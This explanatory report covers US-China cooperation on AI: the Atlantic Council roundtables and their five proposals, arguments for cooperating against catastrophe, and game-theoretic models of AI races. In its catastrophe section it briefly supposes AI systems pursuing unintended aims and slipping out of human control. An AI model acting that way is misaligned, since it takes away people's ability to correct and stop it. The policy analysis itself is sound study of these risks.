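# Cooperation between rival great powers on AI and data

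## The rivals, the roundtables and their five proposals

The United States and China lead every other country in artificial intelligence (AI) by a wide margin, and each government treats the other's progress as a danger. What either country builds can also harm the other through war, misuse or accident. Cooperation on AI and data between such rivals can range from informal talks among scholars to a treaty with inspectors. In 2019 the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, set out to learn what people in Europe, China, India and Africa thought possible. *Smart Partnerships amid Great Power Competition* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler, 2021) frames the project's question as how countries can collaborate on data and AI while growing further apart politically.

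### The two AI powers in late 2026

An AI model is a program that learns its abilities from data. Training and running one takes compute, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. From 2023 to early 2026, every top-ranked model on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI came from an American company. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

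Estimates of the current gap between American and Chinese models vary. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put it at 3 per cent on one benchmark, where a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a broader index, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports those scores and an estimate that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. The broader index deserves more weight because it pools many tests, though its makers had just changed their method. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations kept showing Chinese models behind over the past year, while people in Washington kept describing China as catching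 up. Some Americans attribute part of the Chinese progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The gap in chips is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute in 2026 as Nvidia, its American counterpart. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Neither country is self-sufficient, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

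The US government limits what Nvidia may sell to China through export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive as saying that the company once held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia had 34 per cent and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to shipment figures in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (The Standard).

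Data are harder to count. Roundtable participants mostly assumed that China had more, and Burrows and Mueller-Kaler reasoned that Western demands for privacy and a clear line between state and business kept data from Western developers. Any advantage this gave China has not yet put a Chinese model in the lead.

### Kinds of cooperation

Cooperation can mean coordination or collaboration, which carry very different risks. Coordination means pursuing an agreed aim separately, as when two governments each forbid the same use of AI at home. Collaboration means doing the work together, in a joint laboratory or on a shared data set, and it exposes each side's people and methods to the other. Governments hold official (track-one) talks, while scientists, scholars, companies and former officials hold unofficial (track-two) talks. Track-two talks bind nobody, so they can continue when governments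 are not speaking.

A confidence-building measure is a limited step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a rival's conduct easier to predict. One example would be an incident channel, a standing line on which one government can warn the other of a serious event involving AI. Verification is more demanding because it means checking, by technical means or inspection, that a state or company is doing what it says. The Atlantic Council's looser term, "smart partnership", means practical cooperation on AI and data that continues despite the rivalry. Since 2026 the Trump administration's official term for AI has been "super intelligence", or SI, which elsewhere means AI far more capable than people.

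### Who met, and who paid

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, paid for the meetings. According to the Atlantic Council's *Smart Partnerships Series* page, the work began in mid-2019 as part of a plan to launch the council's GeoTech Center, which opened in March 2020. The grant was for a study of China's role as a "global citizen" and its use of AI as a development tool, so the Chinese participants were the subject of the project as well as partners in it. Mathew Burrows, a former senior official of the US National Intelligence Council, and Julian Mueller-Kaler, a fellow at the GeoTech Center, wrote up the results.

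| Meeting | Date | Local partner | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 16–17 September 2019 | Boao Forum for Asia; Fondation pour la Prospective et Innovation; Lennar International | About 60, in delegations from the United States, China and Europe |
| Brussels | 16 October 2019 | European Parliamentary Research Service | About two dozen, mostly EU officials |
| Berlin | 7 November 2019 | German Council on Foreign Relations | Mostly business people, with policy experts |
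| Beijing (two meetings) | January 2020 | An independent Chinese think tank hosted the second | National-security and government-linked think tanks; then experts close to the foreign ministry |
| Shanghai | January 2020 | None named | University academics, some of whom work with the government or police |
| India (two, online) | 28 April and 12 May 2020 | International Innovation Corps; Observer Research Foundation | Health and technology experts; then Indian officials and businesses with foreign researchers |
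| Africa (online) | 4 June 2020 | None named | A mixed group of experts |

The Atlantic Council gathered these views at meetings of invited participants and ran no survey. Most of the meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The authors' own summaries are the remaining record, and they refer to "most participants" or "one expert" instead of giving names and counts. A single online meeting covered all of Africa. In Beijing, many of the speakers worked in or near the government, so an anonymous remark there could be a personal view or the official line. The summaries are good evidence of which positions existed in 2019 and 2020, but not of how many people held them.

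### Refusal in Paris

According to *Tech Cooperation at a Precarious Junction* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler, 2020), US State Department officials opened the Paris meeting by saying that the United States would not pursue cooperation with China as long as China remained undemocratic and used AI to extend surveillance. They also urged European democracies not to work with China on technology. The Chinese delegation objected strongly, pointing to America's own human-rights record and to what it called illegal interference in other countries' affairs. The exchange alarmed the scientists, academics and business people present, Americans and Chinese among them, who wanted more cooperation.

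The American condition was in practice a refusal, because the Chinese delegates had no power to offer what it required. A government can promise to share accident reports or to keep a certain weapon out of service, but it cannot offer to become a democracy as a concession in talks about AI. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler went further, concluding that Washington would accept a loss for both sides provided that China lost more. That is their reading of the mood, and no American official appears to have put it that way.

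Participants also disagreed about rules, though the split was different. The Europeans wanted binding rules for all players because they thought fear drives the race, and a country would worry less about falling behind if it knew its rivals faced the same limits. Chinese officials, and the Americans still more, cared about a level playing field. In trade disputes that phrase usually means fair access to markets and no unfair advantages, which would leave each country free to build whatever AI it liked. The two demands are compatible, but only the European one would restrict the technology itself. Even so, Burrows and Mueller-Kaler (2021), in *Cooperation in a bipolar world*, found Chinese officials open to developing regulatory frameworks, while many Westerners feared that rules would stifle innovation.

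### Europe's third way

The Europeans in Brussels worried instead about their own future. Several described a "third way" between a Chinese model built around the state and an American one built around companies. Its main instrument was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Foreign companies that want European customers have to obey it, and officials hoped the same market power could spread European rules for AI. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler (2020), in *Europe's Third Way*, report a quip that participants attributed to the EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager: China has all the data, the United States all the money, and Europe all the purpose.

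Participants saw that the plan's goals conflicted, because European companies need data to train AI and the privacy standards that gave Europe its influence made those data harder to collect. One asked how Europe could do both. The closest thing to an answer was a recent agreement with Japan on data flows, but another speaker did not expect a similar agreement with China, which the EU officially calls a "systemic rival". Officials from the European Council admitted that Europe had no single China policy. Some southern and eastern members, which had gained from Chinese investment after the 2008 financial crisis, wanted a softer line than others. One EU official recommended dealing with China in a way that was "Multilateral, non-militaristic, and machiavellian". Another participant thought Europe could mediate between the two powers and help them understand each other.

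In Berlin the business people were gloomier. Choosing a side would cost German exporters dearly, and some already felt pressure to choose because a computer sold in China had to include a Chinese-made control program. A few argued for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the data, infrastructure and rules of its own digital economy, because they thought Europe could trust neither Washington nor Beijing. Others placed Germany firmly in the Western camp, whatever they thought of President Trump. One of them warned that China would buy German goods only until it could make them itself.

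The Berlin meeting also produced the clearest account of China's grievance. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler report in *The Price of Great Power Politics* that one speaker said Chinese people talk of their country's "restoration" where foreigners talk of its rise. Beijing had a seat at the high table, he said, but others kept reminding it who owned the casino. A Chinese government that feels this way will care who writes the rules, and has reason to reject even a sensible one if Washington or Brussels wrote it without China.

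### Beijing and Shanghai

The Chinese participants mostly wanted cooperation to continue and said they were puzzled that Americans saw China as a rival. At the second Beijing meeting, speakers called decoupling, the deliberate separation of the two economies, a "really stupid policy" that would hurt everyone and perhaps China most. They added that China had never claimed to want first place in AI and only wished to be in the leading group. Two months earlier, participants in Berlin had assumed that China was striving for global leadership by 2030. One participant at the first Beijing meeting disagreed with the others about decoupling, arguing that it could help China by exposing its weaknesses and forcing it to fix them. That view looks more plausible now, given how far Huawei has since displaced Nvidia in the Chinese market.

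Burrows and Mueller-Kaler report in *The Dangers of Decoupling* that the Chinese side, when asked for joint projects, proposed joint investment in digital infrastructure, common political guidelines for the use of AI, and shared protection of the core systems that keep the internet running. Some speakers suggested that countries refrain from military uses of AI until international guidelines existed.

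The Chinese experts disagreed about military AI. A speaker at the first meeting argued that a purely civilian approach to regulation was "almost impossible" because armed forces had already adopted AI, and that arms control should be the model. At the second meeting, where many participants had worked in arms control, the experts thought an arms control agreement would be difficult because both countries want to keep their capabilities secret. They had more hope for confidence-building measures. In Shanghai, an academic advised starting with civilian matters and leaving military ones aside at first. One speaker said rivalry should not affect cancer research, but another explained that it does because Chinese medical researchers often work with the military, which makes American colleagues wary of them.

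Participants in Beijing and Shanghai also noted that the two countries had no shared definition of AI, which any agreement to limit or share it would need. One Shanghai academic proposed that the two sides skip the general definition, sort particular uses into sensitive and non-sensitive, and make agreements about the non-sensitive ones. Much of the later cooperation depends on sorting uses in some such way.

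Politics also got in the way in Shanghai, when the discussion turned to Xinjiang, the region in western China where the authorities have interned Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The American participants pressed the subject, and Chinese academics answered that the camps were more like schools than prisons. One suggested that both governments declare Xinjiang a sensitive issue and continue cooperating on technology. The Americans rejected this because they said the treatment of Uyghurs mattered greatly to Western policymakers and public opinion. It is also hard to keep technology separate from the political dispute when it is part of that dispute, and in Paris, American officials had already cited China's use of AI for surveillance as a reason to refuse cooperation.

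### India and Africa

Other countries did not want to choose between the United States and China. *AI, an accelerator of change?* (Mueller-Kaler, 2020) reports that one group at the second Indian meeting argued for a policy of "cyber sovereignty", India's counterpart to digital sovereignty, that would steer between the American and Chinese models. Its supporters disliked the idea of every investment becoming a choice between the two powers. A second group thought the time for balancing was over and that India would certainly not side with China. Suspicion of Chinese investment had been growing, and the government now had to approve such investment in advance.

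Indian participants also proposed that international law recognise two kinds of ownership of personal data, wherever the data are stored. The individual would be the primary owner, and the individual's government would be the secondary owner. This would protect Indians whose data are held on foreign servers. It would also give every government, including China's, a claim on its citizens' data abroad, and other countries are likely to resist that part.

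The first Indian meeting focused on health care, with little discussion of the great powers. Developers in rich countries sell AI largely because it saves on expensive labour. Labour is cheap in India, so the commercial case there is weak even where doctors are scarce. Some engineers trained their systems on American data because they lacked Indian data. Participants expected private hospitals to benefit first.

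*Can AI and Emerging Tech Boost African Development?* (Burrows and Mueller-Kaler, 2020) summarises the African discussion, which began with the idea of the continent as a "blank slate" on which innovators could work before regulators caught up. Other participants saw that as the danger, because without laws a bad investor could bring in harmful technology and leave before a government noticed. Data were scarce here too. Power and internet connections failed, companies would not share data they had paid to collect, and some people who distrusted the collectors gave false answers. As for the rivalry, one speaker simply intended to work with the most competitive companies from the EU, the United States and China. Another participant pointed out that Western limits on exporting cryptographic tools made it easier for China to sell "authoritarian technologies" in their place.

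### The five areas

In January 2021 Burrows and Mueller-Kaler drew on these discussions to propose five areas for cooperation. Most of the five can be traced to a comment made at one of the meetings, which helps show how much participants agreed on each.

**An agreed baseline of harms and benefits.** French participants in Paris, many of whom had worked on climate negotiations, proposed that experts from all countries first agree on what harms and benefits AI brings. Bodies such as the G20 (the group of major economies), the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank could then act on the same facts and coordinate their protections. The model was the process around the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, in which governments bargain under the convention and a separate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, assesses the science. The statements of AI principles that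 the United States, the EU and China had already issued would serve as a starting point. A government that joined would give up little beyond some freedom to dispute inconvenient facts. The Paris participants knew the climate model had limits, since years of agreed science did not stop the first Trump administration from deciding to leave the Paris climate agreement.

**Sharing failures as well as successes.** The idea came from a European government representative who thought that trust had to start at home, between governments, companies and consumers. If a state tried a tax on machines, or software for spotting faked videos, others should hear how it went, especially if it went badly. International and non-governmental organisations would run the exchanges, with a regional emphasis, because some Indian and African technologists expected to learn more from other developing countries than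 from rich ones. But a company that reports a failure helps its competitors and invites scrutiny from its regulator, and a government that reports one to a rival power may reveal a weakness. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler call for a mechanism but offer no reason for anyone to be the first to use it.

**Unofficial exchanges, particularly between the United States and China,** are the only item on the list in which the two rivals are the main parties. Chinese participants had recommended them in Beijing as a substitute for official talks while relations were bad, and several of their institutions already had agreements with American think tanks. The exchanges are expected to build acquaintance and then trust, produce workable policy ideas, and eventually lead to negotiations between governments. The two states need to do almost nothing except grant visas and tolerate the meetings. It is unclear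 whether negotiations would ever follow; in 2021 the authors hoped they would but had no example of it.

**Domestic groups that prepare regulation.** Technology moves faster than governments can absorb it, so Burrows and Mueller-Kaler wanted each country to bring companies, researchers and civil organisations together to lay the groundwork for rules. The Indian and African meetings support this proposal. Participants in India named weak state capacity as a root problem and recalled with approval a practice of publishing draft rules for comment. African participants thought the private sector was "light years ahead" of the public one. Such domestic work is closer to a precondition for cooperation between rivals than a form of it, since a government that cannot write or enforce a rule at home has little to offer in an agreement abroad.

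**AI for health, education, food and infrastructure.** This proposal went no further than drawing attention to organisations that use AI for these purposes, especially in the recovery from Covid-19. The aim was to give the competition "a different spin", a phrase that echoes a speaker at the second Indian meeting. The examples are African. The Rwandan government worked with Zipline, whose drones carry medical supplies. Zindi runs competitions in which data scientists solve problems set by companies and governments. Lydia uses algorithms to decide quickly on loans to small businesses. The paper gives no figures on what these services achieved, and none of them involved Americans and Chinese working together.

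The five proposals leave out binding rules, the main European demand in Paris, and arms control, which some of the Chinese participants had put forward. None of them requires the United States or China to give up a capability or let anyone check its conduct. In effect, Burrows and Mueller-Kaler took the Shanghai academic's advice and began with the least sensitive areas. This makes the proposals easy to accept, but all five could succeed while the dangerous part of the competition continued unchanged.

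### Obstacles

Burrows and Mueller-Kaler doubted that much would happen, and the first reason they gave was a dispute over whether China's rise was legitimate. Many American decision makers believed that China had caught up by stealing intellectual property or forcing companies to hand over technology, and that its progress threatened American leadership. Chinese officials believed that Washington used these accusations to hold their country back. As long as one side doubts that the other's rise is legitimate, even an agreement that helps both looks like an undeserved concession.

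Matters got worse in 2020. China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. The United States restricted some Chinese students and researchers at its universities, pressed its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks and banned some Chinese companies from its market. The pandemic strained relations further. International institutions that might have hosted an agreement were weak, and national rules for the internet were in disorder.

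Another obstacle is that much of AI is dual-use. The same system can serve civilian and military ends, so a rule aimed at one use will affect the other. Burrows and Mueller-Kaler most feared what would happen once leaders saw all technology as a matter of national security. Collaboration would then be hard to justify even where it was harmless, because any gain for the rival would count as a loss. Businesses and philanthropies might try to lead in the governments' place, but the pair did not expect them to achieve much in that political climate.

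### Three scenarios

The 2021 report ends with three possible futures, of which its authors thought *An Unequal World* the most likely. In that scenario, AI deepens divisions within and between countries. Governments weakened by the pandemic fail to retrain workers or pass rules for sharing data. Indian developers leave for the United States and Europe, and those who stay write applications for the wealthy. The United States and China keep competing, but trouble at home gives both a reason to cooperate a little, and the EU does much of the norm-setting.

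In the scenario *A Bipolar World*, the United States and China dominate the international order, and other countries face pressure to choose a side. Competition replaces cooperation entirely. A Biden administration continues to separate the two economies. Washington threatens to withhold intelligence from countries that adopt Chinese 5G and to punish foreign firms that work with Chinese ones, while Beijing rewards its partners with technology. Chinese students leave Western universities, research shifts towards military uses, and war becomes more likely.

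Neither scenario alone describes late 2026 well. The Biden administration continued decoupling, most visibly with the chip controls of October 2022, and other countries have come under pressure. Yet Presidents Trump and Xi were still holding summits in 2026. The competition seems harsher than in the first scenario but still leaves some room for talks.

The hopeful future, *A Multilateral Resurgence*, is the only one in which the two powers agree on anything substantial. They begin with confidence-building measures such as visits by senior delegations. Researchers move between the two countries again, and each government is more open about what it is developing. The two powers then negotiate on standards for autonomous weapons and on safety, ethics and privacy, following the model of the arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow. Other states join later. Developing countries gain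 access to data and expertise from abroad.

In the scenario, the rivals begin to cooperate after a series of confrontations on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. The report dates that crisis to 1963, but it took place in October 1962. The first agreements that followed it, including one for a direct line between Washington and Moscow, came in 1963. Many roundtable participants feared that governments would likewise see the need for international regulation only after a catastrophe.

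## The argument that rivals must cooperate to avoid catastrophe

Since the roundtables, people in Washington and Beijing have made a case for cooperating before any catastrophe happens. It rests on self-interest and needs no goodwill between the two countries:

1. Some of the harms AI can do cross borders, whichever country caused them.
2. Neither the United States nor China can prevent those harms alone.
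3. Racing each other makes both countries less careful.
4. Each country therefore does better with some cooperation than with none.

The conclusion is modest, since either a telephone hotline between governments or a treaty with inspectors would satisfy it. The premises are harder to judge because they apply to some catastrophes better than others. One is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people cannot stop it. Another is an attack by a third party, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus or break into a power grid. A third is accidental war, in which faulty software or a rushed decision turns an incident between armed forces into a conflict.

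### How well the premises hold

Few people who take these dangers seriously doubt that they would cross borders. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which the United States and China both signed, calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects similar statements from experts and officials in both countries. In one, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improvement, would by default end in catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the worry exists in both countries but not how common it is.

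The claim that neither power can prevent the harm alone is true of accidental war, which involves both powers, and partly true of attacks by third parties. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview, which had found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected Chinese models to match it within six to twelve months. A country can use that time to repair its own software, but it cannot stop an attacker from later using a model built elsewhere.

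The claim that rivals must cooperate is weaker than it seems when the danger is loss of control over AI. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the American government could slow the most advanced work without other countries' agreement. But Chinese developers are only months behind, so restraint by the United States alone would probably delay the danger by months.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a formula to explain why rivals would race at the expense of safety. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability, multiplied by a number representing the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that pauses to do more of it becomes less secure whenever the other continues. Both then cut safety to the lowest level they can tolerate. This result follows easily because the formula has no term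 for the catastrophe itself, so the governments in the model care only about relative power.

The better evidence comes from people in the race. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI development to slow down so safety measures could catch up. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said progress "should be slower" and that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. Critics suspect the big companies of wanting rules that would keep out newcomers. These companies also compete mainly with one another, while the argument depends on rivalry between countries adding to the pressure. President Trump gave some evidence that it does when reporters asked him, the day after Amodei's appeal, whether the industry should slow down. He answered that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it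 that way.

### Kissinger and Allison

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison (2023) wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, had negotiated arms control with Moscow, and Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. They based their argument on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to defeat each other but still found "islands of shared interests". Neither wanted other states or terrorists to get nuclear weapons. They banned atmospheric tests to protect their own citizens from fallout, and they tacitly agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Kissinger and Allison argue that the United States and China now have a similar opportunity, because only they can train the most advanced models.

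Kissinger and Allison did not expect either power to give up AI. They wrote that no great power had ever given up a technology while it feared that a competitor might use it against them, and they dismissed calls for a pause or a global AI authority as repeats of failed nuclear proposals. In 1946 the Truman administration offered to hand America's atomic bombs to a United Nations authority if every other country agreed not to build any. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan, and within three years the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

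Their own proposals were smaller. President Biden and President Xi would meet in private, and each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing about them and how it kept its companies from exporting those risks. A group of scientists from both countries would advise the two leaders. Formal negotiations would come later, leading to an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. After leaving office, Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, made a similar case in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He wrote that neither side could safely race ahead without engaging the other on the dangers.

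The nuclear comparison has weak points, and Kissinger and Allison named most of them. Governments built the bomb, but private companies lead AI development. A rival can count warheads and missiles but not software. AI also advances too fast for long negotiations. These differences weaken the comparison more than they acknowledged, because most of the agreements they admired took years to negotiate and limited things that satellites could see. The nuclear record is better evidence that enemies can recognise a common danger than that they can write an AI treaty in time.

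### The Qiushi essay

Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) covers all three kinds of catastrophe in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), published in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals people did not expect and even threaten human survival. The article also reports that criminals used AI in 2026 for automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and that investigators traced the sources to several countries. It warns that military command systems that shorten decision times make it easier for an algorithm's mistake to escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan concludes that no country can control such risks or handle the emergencies alone.

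The essay also gives a practical example of the damage that poor coordination does. In 2026, several flaws turned up in AI models used worldwide, and a single flaw harmed companies in dozens of countries. Governments had different rules on who must report a flaw, how serious it must be and when to make it public, which delayed the response. The example is useful support for the argument because better coordination could have shortened this ordinary failure.

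Qing Yuan disagrees with Kissinger and Allison about who should make the agreements. Kissinger and Allison wanted the two leading powers to talk first and bring in the rest of the world later. Qing Yuan wants the main part to go to the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in 2026, and condemns small clubs that bypass the UN. The usual American argument is that rivalry is harmful because racing makes developers careless. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive groupings, and does not ask Chinese developers to slow down. In Qing Yuan's view, these controls and groupings destroy trust, which stalls cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

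Qing Yuan's remedy is oddly mild for a threat to human survival. Rivals would start by cooperating on low-sensitivity matters, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, and move on to harder ones as trust grows. A Shanghai academic gave the Atlantic Council much the same advice in 2020. None of those projects would make loss of control less likely, so the case for them depends entirely on the trust they create.

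How far the essay reflects the government's position is also uncertain. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post acknowledges that the warning may be the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The editors have at least stood by it, since Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the passage on the journal's website eleven days later. Chinese officials had in any case already been preparing for some of these risks, as The Straits Times reported in September in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

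### A worked game

Even if two rival countries agree that they share a danger, it may still be rational for each not to cooperate. In a simple game, each country chooses whether to restrain its AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival restrains (5 instead of 4) or races (2 instead of 0), but both would do better if they both restrained than if they both raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

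Now suppose that racing by anyone creates a risk of catastrophe that harms both countries equally. Call the expected loss *c*, which is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by its probability. A disaster that costs 30 points and has a one-in-ten chance of happening gives a *c* of 3. The loss applies to every outcome except the one in which both restrain:

| | Country B restrains | Country B races |
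|---|---|---|
| **Country A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0 − *c*, B gets 5 − *c* |
| **Country A races** | A gets 5 − *c*, B gets 0 − *c* | A gets 2 − *c*, B gets 2 − *c* |

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. If A restrains, it can expect 4*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. If A races, it can expect 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *c*, which simplifies to 3*p* + 2 − *c*. Restraint is better for A when *p* exceeds 2/(1 + *c*).

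With a *c* of 3, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. With a *c* of 9, a chance of one in five is enough. If *c* is 1 or less, racing is the better choice however much the two countries trust each other. No value of *c* reduces the required trust to zero, because a country that is certain its rival will race suffers the shared loss whatever it does, and holding back would only add the loss from falling behind. Shared danger therefore makes cooperation rational only when there is also enough trust.

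This last result assumes, perhaps wrongly, that two racers are no more dangerous than one. Suppose the second racer adds an expected loss of *d*. If *d* is greater than 2 and *c* is greater than 1, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, and trust no longer matters. So it matters a great deal whether a country can lower the risk by slowing down alone. If the danger comes from the most capable system in existence, the leader has a better chance of doing this than the follower.

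### Racing to the precipice

In the worked game a country either races or does not, but in practice a developer chooses how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and later writers have most often started from their model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not work as intended, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

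A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that sees another win safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The model covers three states of knowledge, and the results are easiest to see with two teams, full enmity and a *µ* of 2. When the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a small cut in safety doesn't raise a team's chance of winning enough to justify the danger, so both take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to compensate, and the risk rises to one in three. When everyone's capability is public, the risk rises to five in twelve.

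Public knowledge is dangerous here when the race is close, because both teams know how close it is. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. That is worth doing unless the leader has already cut its safety to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is ahead by 0.3 therefore cuts its safety to 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, while one that is ahead by 1 or more can remain completely safe.

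Halving enmity (*e*) in the same example cuts the risk under public knowledge from about 42 per cent to about 23 per cent. More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams instead of two, even the ignorant teams run a 60 per cent risk. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low.

These percentages come from invented numbers and are not forecasts. The model's main lesson for cooperation is that publishing each side's progress could make both less careful. But Armstrong and colleagues also noted that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to achieve.

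### Later models

In the 2013 model a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, and each team chooses its safety level only once. Later work has changed both assumptions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Two states choose between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing, which is completely safe but slower. A safe victory is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control. When the states are equally matched, the winner takes everything, and racing gives a strong advantage, the paper's formulas give turning points at *C* values of about 1.6 and 8.9. Below the first, both states race. Above the second, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each wants to match the other's choice, much as in the worked game. If the loser keeps 30 per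 cent of the prize, the turning points fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

When one state is well ahead, it is likely to win anyway and gains little by taking risks, so it may choose to pause. The follower may then race to exploit the opening, which is roughly what many Americans fear China would do. In the equations, however, one state still wins the race to superintelligence even when both "pause", so the model describes slow and careful development better than it describes a moratorium. Roussel and colleagues call one of their variables uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the equations somebody always builds it. Two of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

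*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time between two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment and can see what the other does. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, slower than top development speed. Disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, and it becomes more likely as the gap widens. A company can race at top speed or pace itself to stay level with safety knowledge.

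The outcome depends on how high the risk is:

- When it is lower than the growth in profit that both companies give up by pacing together, they race.
- When it is higher than the growth a company gives up by pacing alone, permanent racing is no longer stable, because slowing down pays even against a rival that never does.
- Between those levels, racing and pacing are both stable, and what happens depends on what each company expects of the other.

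In one example from the middle range, a company that slows down against a rival determined to race ends up with 0.3396 instead of 0.3448, a loss of less than 2 per cent. Even that small loss makes slowing down irrational, so the company races. Faster progress in safety makes a slower pace easier to sustain, so rivals have a reason to want each other's safety research to succeed.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a company can conceal its newest models for a while, it can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. The 2013 result seems to contradict this because it concerns a different kind of information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how close the race is and can respond only by taking more risk. In the newer model, each company learns whether the other has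 kept to a slower pace and can respond to a breach by speeding up. An agreement between rivals would benefit from showing each side whether the other is complying without revealing much about how close the race is. Inspectors might confirm, for example, that a developer has stayed below a limit without disclosing how good its best model is.

The newer models include only two players, a simplification that matters for the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists this as a limitation of its own model because private companies and smaller states may also be racing. A government that agreed to restraint would still have to make its own companies comply. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies and say only that their results might apply to the two countries.

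### Keeping the lead

The most influential objection in Washington is that the leading country has more to lose from cooperation. Trump told reporters on 13 September 2026 that he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help to deal with the risks. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) also quotes him as blaming "negative forces" for the warnings. Eleven days later, as Xi arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

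*Racing to the Precipice* gives this objection some support, since a competitor whose lead is large and well known can be careful. But that depends on its lead over the nearest competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely, so a comfortable American lead over China would not by itself let any of them relax. A lead may also help diplomacy. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in May that AI talks with China were possible "because we are in the lead".

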